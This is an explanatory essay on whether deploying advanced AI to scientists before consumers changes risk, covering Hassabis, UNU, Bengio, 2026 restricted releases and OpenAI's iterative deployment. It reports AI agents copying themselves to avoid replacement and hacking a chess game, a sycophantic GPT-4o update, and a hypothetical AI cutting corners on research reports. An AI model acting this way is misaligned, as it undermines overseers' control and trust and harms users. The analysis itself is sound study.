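# Does deploying advanced AI in science before consumer products change the risk?

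## What does it mean to deploy AI in science first?

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use, whether by its developer, a few selected organisations or the public. The same AI model can now serve chemists, office workers, schoolchildren and armies, so developers and governments can choose a deployment order, meaning which uses get a given level of capability first and how long the others wait. A science-first order gives researchers a new capability before the general public gets it, while a consumer-first order gives it to the general public immediately or before other uses.

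Demis Hassabis is among the best-known people to have said that AI was deployed in the wrong order, with consumer products ahead of science. He co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and is its chief executive. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he told the Guardian he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and used it on problems such as cancer. In April 2026, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, the interviewer Cleo Abram read back his statement that he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that", and asked him what the world had gained and lost by going the other way.

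### The order Hassabis wanted

Hassabis answered with the plan he had had for decades. The best scientists would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, in a joint effort like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states runs. They would criticise each other's ideas and make sure they understood each step. He told Abram that this might have taken a decade or even two longer. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, he put the delay at perhaps ten years. He argued that nobody would have had to wait that long for the benefits, because the same scientists could "break off bits" of the general technology and turn them into specialised systems for new medicines, materials or sources of energy.

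The plan was upset when machines learned to handle language sooner than Hassabis had expected. He had thought that words and abstractions would require one, two or three more breakthroughs, but transformers, a neural-network design invented by Google researchers, were enough once developers added some training by reward. Google had systems roughly equal to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Its researchers were so familiar with the flaws of those systems, especially their tendency to make things up, that they did not foresee how many uses people would find for them. Crouse quotes Hassabis as saying the lesson was that you can be "a bit too close to your own technology". Commercial rivalry then set the pace, and rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure. He describes the laboratories as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants a catastrophe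 but a developer that spends more time on safety loses ground to one that does not.

He thinks the actual course has had some benefits. He granted to Abram that everyone can now use AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and that society is getting used to the technology gradually, when it might have met AGI all at once. He also granted that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them. OpenAI gives much the same reasons for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public in small steps to learn from their use. The point about stress-testing is in tension with the CERN plan, since a closed facility with a few thousand scientists would have had to find the same faults with a tiny fraction of the testers.

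Hassabis's preference also counted for little against competition. After ChatGPT appeared, he became head of all of Google's AI work, including consumer products. In July 2026 he was calling for an AI standards body (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). He stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026) and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

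### The United Nations University's case

Hassabis was describing a wish. *The Great AI Release*, an essay from the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's academic arm, argues for something similar. It says that scientific uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, should have had priority over public ones.

UNU bases its case for deploying AI in science first on the conditions in which scientists work. Researchers test an AI system's output against experiments, referees review the resulting paper, and other groups try to replicate it. Ethics boards and expert committees oversee the work, so any ethical problems are handled within established procedures. The computing power also goes to work on climate, disease, energy and food, whereas much of it goes to general queries when the public uses AI. UNU contrasts this with the harms it attributes to public release: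 deepfakes and synthetic news, better phishing, threats to jobs without retraining, unsettled copyright questions, and a widening gap between people who can use AI well and those who can't.

Those safeguards exist and are a good defence against false findings, but they are much weaker against misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. A referee who reads a paper on a new battery material months after the work cannot see what the AI system did on the laboratory's computers. An ethics board that approves a patient trial has no routine for asking whether the model that helped design it had its own aim. UNU cites no case in which peer review or an ethics board caught a misbehaving AI system.

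UNU is more persuasive on why nobody could have confined AI to institutions. Companies that held back would have lost the market to less cautious rivals. Open models, such as Meta's LLaMA and the French company Mistral's, would have brought the capability to the public whatever any single company decided. This point is weaker than it looks, because LLaMA and Mistral's models both came out after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how soon they would have appeared without it. Restriction would also have deprived people of accessibility tools for disabled users, educational help in poorly served communities, and small inventions that no research institute would have thought worth pursuing.

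UNU recommends "parallel development". Science gets priority for computing power, money and talent, while the public gets a phased rollout that begins with low-risk uses. Each wider phase has to wait for AI education programmes, content verification tools and regulation. This is much milder than science first in the strict sense, because the public rollout depends on these safeguards rather than on how far the scientists have got.

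### Three policies under one name

Hassabis and UNU both hold up AlphaFold as the example to follow, but they recommend different things. "Science first" can mean building narrow tools for science, giving a general model to scientists before others, or letting a developer's own researchers use a general model before outsiders do, and these approaches carry very different risks.

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein will fold into from its sequence of amino acids. An average protein could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to try one by one. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) explains that AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades with expensive equipment, and used the patterns it found to narrow the search to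 a small set of plausible shapes. It takes a few seconds per protein. Over about a year, Google DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis said at Stanford that some three million researchers in 190 countries have used it.

AlphaFold cannot write a phishing message, deceive its user or make plans, so it does not pose most of the risks people fear from advanced AI. The remaining risk is misuse, people using an AI system to do harm on purpose, and only within the tool's own field. In biology, that risk is still significant. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes a widespread worry that terrorists could use AI-based biological design tools to make a deadly and highly transmissible virus. Google DeepMind limited AlphaFold's task but let anyone, scientist or not, look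 up its predicted structures in a database, so we can learn very little from AlphaFold about what happens when scientists get access and the public does not.

Narrow tools are also unsuited to many problems. Hassabis looks for problems with three features: a vast space of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding has all three, but a historian's question or the choice of which hypothesis to test next usually does not. For those, a researcher would want a general model, which can do many kinds of task.

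Giving a general model to scientists first restricts who can use it. The developer might use trusted access, which limits a model or its riskier capabilities to vetted organisations, and delay general release, which makes a model available to anyone who signs up. Meta tried something like this in February 2023, when it offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where anyone could download them. UNU now lists LLaMA among the reasons why restriction could not work. Even without a leak, a general model given to scientists still has all its other abilities. IFP observes that systems able to speed up medical research in general could also help to engineer biological weapons. Vetting reduces the number of people who might try this, but it doesn't make the model less able to help them.

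Internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it, can also be mistaken for deployment in science first, since the people who use the model are researchers. Before November 2022, for example, Google had a capable chatbot that its staff could study, while the public could neither misuse it nor learn much about it. Even Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the world's most-cited computer scientist, had thought that human-level AI was decades away. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) recalls that he changed his mind in January 2023, shortly after the consumer release of ChatGPT, and that the chatbot's abilities worried him less than learning how far private laboratories had already got. Internal deployment is also well suited to AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces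 better AI systems. By 2025 Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's own coding tool, Claude Code, according to IFP.

Hassabis's plan combines narrow tools for the world with a general system that stays inside the facility until it is finished. Scientists elsewhere would have had no early access to the general system. UNU is arguing about general models, but its best evidence comes from a narrow tool, AlphaFold. AlphaFold's good record is a reason to build more tools like it, but it gives little reason to think that a general model would have been equally harmless in the same laboratories.

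### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a design for a kind of AI system, not a proposal to deploy AI in science first. Most leading developers are building agents, which act on their own to pursue a goal. Bengio thinks the danger lies in agents, and he points to experiments in which they copied themselves to avoid replacement or hacked a computer to avoid losing at chess. A Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would build a model of the world, which might include the laws of physics or what psychologists know about people. From this model it would generate hypotheses that could explain the data, then use them to justify its predictions. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, while current models' training rewards imitating or pleasing people.

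Bengio sees three uses for Scientist AI. It could check an agent's planned actions and block any whose risk of harm passes a set threshold. It could help scientists with research, offering explanations with their grounds accurately stated. It could also help people design more powerful AI safely. He claims that the system becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power, because a model that completely minimised its training objective would give the uniquely correct probabilities. Real training stops short of that ideal, so experiments are needed to find out how an incompletely trained Scientist AI behaves.

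This does not determine who should have AI first. A company could use a Scientist AI as a safeguard in a consumer product, and the public would benefit first. A university could give its chemists early access to an ordinary agent, which would still have any unintended goals it had picked up in training. Bengio also wants a Scientist AI to be a generalist rather than a narrow tool. He does propose an order of development, in which developers build systems without goals before anything more powerful, so that the safer systems can help with the more dangerous ones.

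### Why order might matter at all

That reasoning is a form of differential technology development, an idea introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that people may not be able to stop a technology for good, but they can often influence which of two technologies comes first, and that the order can matter more than the speed. Suppose that a broad vaccine and a cheap method of engineering viruses will both exist by 2040. If the vaccine comes first, the world has a defence ready, but if it comes five years after the method, those five years are very dangerous. The policy that follows is to speed up protective technologies and slow down hazardous ones.

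IFP applies this to AI in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for projects in science and security. Its central claim is that AI progress is path-dependent, meaning that early steps change where the technology ends up, and it gives three reasons. First, today's strongest models are general-purpose, so people could use them for a very wide range of good and bad purposes. Second, many capabilities can be used for both attack and defense. AI that helps design a virus can also help monitor for new pathogens, and AI that breaks into computer systems can also find and patch the holes. Third, progress depends on starting conditions. AI improves fastest where data is plentiful and there is no slow step in the physical world, so a government that opens up a dataset can change which capability comes first.

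The order matters more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, IFP thinks defenders can use a new capability about as quickly as attackers can, so speeding up defence may be enough. Defence looks harder in parts of biology, because vaccines and air-disinfecting lamps take years to roll out and an epidemic can spread before they are ready. IFP therefore also wants to keep some capabilities from people who would misuse them, for instance by having companies that sell custom DNA screen their customers.

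IFP also criticizes differential technology development, arguing that the idea in its original form considers only the risks of new technology and leaves out the harm caused by delay. The grantmaker Jacob Trefethen has listed medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year if they existed. IFP's criticism also bears on Hassabis's plan, because the harm from delaying AGI by ten or twenty years would depend on how much general models would have sped up such work and how much of it narrow tools could have done in the meantime.

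Bostrom and IFP write mainly about what people build, whereas deployment order is about who gets to use a capability once it exists. The two are linked because use brings in money, data and attention, which steer what developers build next. IFP gives two examples. Google worked on language because better search results sold more advertisements, and that work produced the transformer. Makers of graphics chips were serving video gamers, and their chips turned out to be just what large neural networks needed. Both cases are evidence of path dependence, but they also weaken the case for trying to plan the path. In each, a product for the general public funded something that researchers later could not do without, and IFP concedes that hardly anyone could have predicted it.

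### Four first uses and four effects

Advanced AI could be deployed first in science, consumer products, business automation (firms handing over parts of their work to AI) or defence (armed forces and intelligence agencies). The order among these four could change the risk in several ways, and these effects can conflict. For example, limiting a model to a small group of vetted users leaves fewer people to misuse it, but also fewer to notice that something is wrong with it.

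- **Feedback on misalignment** is how soon anyone notices that a system is pursuing the wrong thing. Scientists may check its work more closely than other users do, while consumers will try it in far more situations.
- **Visibility of incidents** is whether outsiders learn of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A chatbot that misbehaves in public has witnesses who can post what they saw, and a laboratory, a firm or an army can keep the same event to itself.
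- **Race dynamics** are the competitive pressures that push developers or states to move faster and spend less effort on safety. A popular product or a new weapon shows rivals what they are missing, and a research tool may do so more quietly.
- **Misuse** depends on who has access and on how well prepared everyone else is. Each new group of users brings in some people with bad intentions, and each month of delay gives defenders time to patch software, stock protective equipment or screen orders for DNA.

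## In what order has AI been deployed so far?

Until about 2020, most AI systems were narrow tools, each released to the people it was made for. OpenAI sold the first successful general model to software developers, and after ChatGPT, most new models reached consumers and businesses at almost the same time. In 2026, AI developers began to restrict certain capabilities to vetted organisations, some of which do scientific research.

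### Narrow tools

Image recognition reached consumers before it reached soldiers. Google Photos, which could find pictures of dogs or beaches in someone's collection, opened to the public in May 2015. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. American forces were using the software against Islamic State by that December. Google supplied some of the technology, but employee protests led it not to renew the contract.

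Only DeepMind's own scientists had access to AlphaFold 2 before the public did. DeepMind demonstrated its accuracy at a protein-prediction contest in November 2020, then published the code and opened a database of its predictions seven and a half months later, in July 2021. Academic scientists got some priority with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. Google DeepMind put it on a free website for non-commercial research in May 2024, and in November it let academics apply for a copy to run themselves. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, could use it commercially from the start, so business interest explains the limits on commercial use at least as well as safety does.

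### General models up to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February but withheld the full one for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It first gave the full model to four research groups to study its possible misuse, then released it to everyone in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

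GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and OpenAI sold access to it without publishing the model. From June 2020, selected developers could send text from their own software to OpenAI's computers and get a reply. Other developers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. Most members of the public who used GPT-3 in those years did so through another company's product, such as a tool for writing advertisements.

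ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was a smaller technical advance than it seemed. It added a new, free chat interface to a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to pay to use an earlier model in that series since March. By then Anthropic also had a chatbot, Claude, but had decided not to release it.

Consumers were then among the first to get new models. When Microsoft invited the public to test a chat feature in its Bing search engine in February 2023, Bing was already running GPT-4. Microsoft disclosed this five weeks later, on the day ChatGPT's paying subscribers got GPT-4. Most developers did not get access until July. In August 2025, free ChatGPT users and developers got GPT-5 on the same day, and large companies and universities with their own accounts got it a week later.

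Scientists did not get new models before the public did. They used the same subscriptions as everyone else, and when Google offered selected research organisations an "AI co-scientist" in February 2025, it was built on Gemini 2.0, a model already open to the public. Defence agencies usually got access even later. Anthropic released its Claude 3 models to the public in March 2024 but did not announce until November that American intelligence and defence agencies would get them, through the data-analysis firm Palantir.

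### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it did not plan to put on general release because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool, and it attributes these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, which is also what ordinary customers pay for.

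Anthropic chose the first users through a trusted access scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

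The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a company also advertises its product when it calls it too dangerous to release. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) checked one of Anthropic's claims. He found OpenBSD's fix, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Opus 4.6. When given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Willison concluded that Anthropic's caution was justified.

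By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Checking the flaws, reporting them and writing patches now took longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also said that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

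### How long the public waited

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. They pass these requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic said at the launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover.

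Most of a Mythos-class model's capabilities reached general release 63 days after restricted access began. The delay was longer in practice, because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates Fable 5's return to 1 July, 85 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. After eight months, the hacking skills have still not been generally released.

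The defenders' lead also began before 7 April. By then, some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and the OpenBSD repair came 13 days before the announcement.

Anthropic says it chose the release date based on the state of its safeguards. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That is hard to reconcile with the statement of 2 June, although Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards were presumably nearly finished. Neither announcement made the release depend on how many flaws the defenders had patched. Anthropic needed nine weeks to build the safeguards, which may have been more or less time than the defenders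 needed.

### Biologists behind the public, and ahead of it

Fable 5 was available for work in other fields before biology. From 9 June, lawyers and physicists could use the new model for their work, while biologists who asked about biology would mostly get answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block after a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was harmless, and doctors use it to carry gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

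Anthropic promised in June that some biomedical researchers could use Mythos 5 without the biology safeguards "in the coming weeks". iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) dates Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program to 1 September, 12 weeks after the public got Fable 5. Anthropic's own protein designers were already using Mythos 5 by the June launch, when the company reported that the model had made parts of their drug-design work about ten times faster.

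OpenAI did put biologists ahead of the public with GPT‑Rosalind, a model built for them that the general public still cannot use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a preview on 16 April for qualified business customers in the United States. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute. OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September, 148 days after the American launch, and said eligible organisations worldwide could now use the model. Organisations outside the United States may have had access sooner, because OpenAI's undated post *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* also announces worldwide access.

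Vetted researchers with access to GPT-Rosalind got a somewhat better tool than everyone else, which is a mild form of deploying AI in science first. On OpenAI's own tests, the updated GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the company's general model, GPT-5.5, and 21.6% in genomics, against 20.4%. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory procedures, at 63.2% against 55.8%. A scientist without access to GPT-Rosalind could therefore get most of the same performance from GPT-5.5, unless a safeguard blocked the question. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

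### A pause at the government's request

The developers of Mythos and GPT-Rosalind chose to restrict access themselves, but OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Officials were worried about security and were still working out how to test new models. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 government-approved companies got a preview on 26 June.

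The preview ran through OpenAI's developer interface and its coding tool, Codex, with ChatGPT to follow, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, dates the general release to Thursday 9 July. Businesses again got access before consumers, as they had in 2020, but only by 13 days. The pause gave officials time to test the model, but the preview companies could do little in that time that others could not soon do too.

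### One model in two forms

On 9 November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together, so the public no longer had to wait for a new model. The two are again one model with two sets of safeguards, and they launched at the same price. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable 5.2, and developers can build it into their own products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications the safeguards send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* that the safeguards still stop most questions about research biology. However, Anthropic says they block safe requests by mistake 55% less often than in the previous version.

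Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since October, and life scientists apply through the programme that began in September. By default, Anthropic keeps users' prompts to both models, and the replies, for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

Restricting access to Mythos 5.2 has little effect on most of science. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so a physicist or a mathematician has little reason to apply for access to Mythos. The difference between the models matters to people who study viruses or look for security flaws.

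A model's name is now a poor guide to how dangerous it would be without safeguards. Anthropic introduced Opus 5.5 in July and recommends it for everyday work, while Mythos 5.1 came out in September for vetted users only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Opus 5.5's score on a hacking benchmark with the safeguards off as 67.6%. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 was also ahead in protein design, by 82.6% to 79.1%. Ordinary customers were using a model that was better at hacking than the restricted one, and only the safeguards kept that skill from them. This is why the Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 5.5, letting approved security teams use it with fewer blocks.

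OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both developers now stage deployment mainly by deciding which users get which capabilities, and much less by choosing which market gets a model first. The vetted groups also don't match the usual categories. JPMorganChase and Moderna are both businesses, but JPMorganChase got Mythos Preview to defend its systems and Moderna got GPT-Rosalind to do science.

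### The delays compared

| Capability | First users | Next users | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Consumers, May 2015 | US armed forces, December 2017 | About 2½ years |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, November 2020 | Everyone, July 2021 | 7½ months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial researchers (website) and Isomorphic Labs, May 2024 | Academics running their own copy, November 2024 | 6 months |
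| Full GPT-2 | OpenAI and four research groups, 2019 | Everyone, November 2019 | Nearly 9 months from the announcement |
| GPT-3 | Selected developers, June 2020 | Other developers, November 2021 | 17 months |
| GPT-3.5 | Developers, March 2022 | Consumers, through ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT subscribers, March 2023 | Most developers, July 2023 | 16 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Consumers and developers, August 2025 | Large companies and universities, August 2025 | 1 week |
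| Mythos class: most abilities | Glasswing partners, 7 April 2026 | General public, 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks (12 counting to Fable 5's return) |
| Mythos class: hacking | Glasswing partners, 7 April 2026 | General public | 8 months so far |
| Mythos class: research biology | Anthropic's own scientists, by 9 June 2026 | Vetted life scientists, by 1 September 2026 | Up to 12 weeks from launch |
| GPT-Rosalind | Vetted US organisations, 16 April 2026 | Eligible organisations worldwide, by 11 September 2026 | Up to 21 weeks |
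| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies, 26 June 2026 | General public, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: most abilities | General public and vetted users, 9 November 2026 | None left waiting | None |

These delays are much shorter than the ten or twenty years Hassabis had in mind. When a developer has held back a whole model in 2026, the public has waited weeks. Only restrictions on particular capabilities have lasted longer, and rivals could make those ineffective by releasing models without them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or as early as December 2026, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

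The table leaves out a good deal because armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely announce what they use, and developers don't usually say when their own staff started using a model. Both groups may have been first more often than the table shows. The restricted releases of 2026 also come from only two companies and cover about seven months, which is too little evidence to tell a lasting change from one year of caution.

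Incident counts also can't show which order is safer, because nobody assigned models to users at random. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, and chose partners with security teams and strong reasons to be careful. Mythos Preview might therefore have caused less harm than an ordinary chatbot because of the partners' skill, or more because of its own abilities. The fairest available comparison is between Fable and Mythos, which are the same model under different safeguards, but even there the vetted users are different people who ask for different things.

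## Which early users would reveal misalignment soonest?

Developers test each model before they release it, but they miss some faults. The first users then determine which of those faults come to light, and when. OpenAI has made the best-known case for relying on the general public to find them.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single jump from toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, of which the first AGI will be just one. If AGI came in one jump, people could only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. But today's model resembles the next one if progress is gradual, so developers can learn from its use how to make its successor safe. OpenAI writes that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

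The argument depends on AI being hard to predict. In an earlier statement of its plans, OpenAI noted that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and proposed releasing weaker systems first to avoid having only one chance to get AGI right. But it also said that the harms of deployment might one day outweigh the benefits, and its later post mentions limiting a model to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies that the model has developed. The last option would be close to Hassabis's plan.

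Real use makes the next model safer only if a fault appears in that use and somebody recognises it. The developer must then be able to withdraw or repair the model before the fault does much harm, and the lesson must apply to the next model. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI gave its cautious release of GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped make the decisions about GPT-2, called this rewriting history. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He said none of the caution came from a belief that AGI would arrive in a jump. He also feared that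 the new version of events set up a burden of proof under which a developer keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The evidence favours Brundage's view, because four research groups had studied the full model for possible misuse before OpenAI released it to everyone. If the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment, iterative deployment can start with researchers.

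In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that releasing current models does more good than harm, given proper precautions. But he thinks GPT-2 looks harmless only in hindsight, and that the purpose of releasing it in steps was to test whether it was harmless while OpenAI could still turn it off. He distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and says a developer can responsibly try more with a closed group of users because it has better options if something goes wrong. He adds that iterative deployment is only good if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

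Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. In 2026, Anthropic released models often, with new Mythos-class models in June, September and November, but the first model of that class was a large step because it was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Experience with the predecessor's users would have taught Anthropic little about a model with that skill.

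### A model of recognised failures

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of users can help:

**recognised failures = sessions × failure rate × share of failures that users recognise**

A session is one conversation or task. The failure rate is the fraction of sessions in which the system pursues something nobody intended. All figures below are invented.

Suppose a model fails once in every million sessions. Scientists use it for 3 million sessions a month, so they meet three failures. Because they check their work, they recognise half of them, or 1.5 a month. Consumers use it for 30 billion sessions a month and meet 30,000 failures. They recognise only one in a thousand, but that is still 30 a month, 20 times as many as the scientists. The two groups would recognise the same number only if consumers recognised one failure in 20,000.

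If recognised failures come at random but at a steady rate, the scientists will wait an average of 20 days for the first one, and the consumers one day. By then, the scientists will have had an average of two failures and the consumers a thousand. Adding users shortens the wait but doesn't change the average number of failures before somebody recognises one, which depends only on the share of failures that users recognise.

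"Soonest" can mean the earliest date or the fewest failures, and here the two meanings favour different users. For a mild fault, such as a tendency to praise bad poems, a thousand failures may be acceptable if they reveal the fault 19 days earlier. For a fault that can ruin someone's life, they probably aren't. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was objecting to such failures when he told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. If a single failure could be catastrophic, it isn't acceptable to rely on either group of users to detect the fault.

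The calculation also assumes that failures are equally likely in every session, which won't be true of many kinds of misalignment. An AI system might cut corners only when it has spent days on a research problem, run many experiments and has to report on them. Suppose that 30,000 of the scientists' 3 million sessions are of this kind, and that one in 10,000 of those goes wrong. Scientists again meet three failures a month and recognise 1.5. Consumers will never meet the fault in their 30 billion sessions, because asking for recipes and holiday plans doesn't create the conditions for it.

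| Where the fault arises | Users | Failures a month | Recognised a month | Average wait for the first | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any session | Scientists | 3 | 1.5 | 20 days | 2 |
| Any session | Consumers | 30,000 | 30 | 1 day | 1,000 |
| Long research tasks only | Scientists | 3 | 1.5 | 20 days | 2 |
| Long research tasks only | Consumers | 0 | 0 | No limit | None |

Samples of real scientific use can be small enough to miss rare failures. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions to learn how scientists use Claude. If failures occurred once per million sessions, a sample of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of containing any.

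In this model, general release also has an advantage because it includes scientists, so the developer gets their sessions as well as the consumers'. Releasing an AI to scientists alone would reveal a fault sooner only if it led them to use the AI more or watch it more closely. It would more reliably reduce the number of failures before the fault is found.

### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

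OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is close to a fair test of the argument for wide use. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each was a modest change to a model that OpenAI ran on its own computers and could replace within a day. These are the frequent, small releases Trager had in mind.

The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it praising almost any idea uncritically and supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI itself said that, among other faults, the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

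OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results from the automated tests and the A/B test, and decided to launch.

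The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days. By the end of the month, Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists looking to write about it.

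This is good evidence for OpenAI's central claim. Three days of mass use exposed a fault that a well-funded laboratory had missed, and the company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. But the people in the A/B test were ordinary users too, and they approved of the model. Flattery is probably pleasant in a single reply and easier to recognise when people compare screenshots. In terms of the analytical model, consumers recognised a small share of a very large number of failures.

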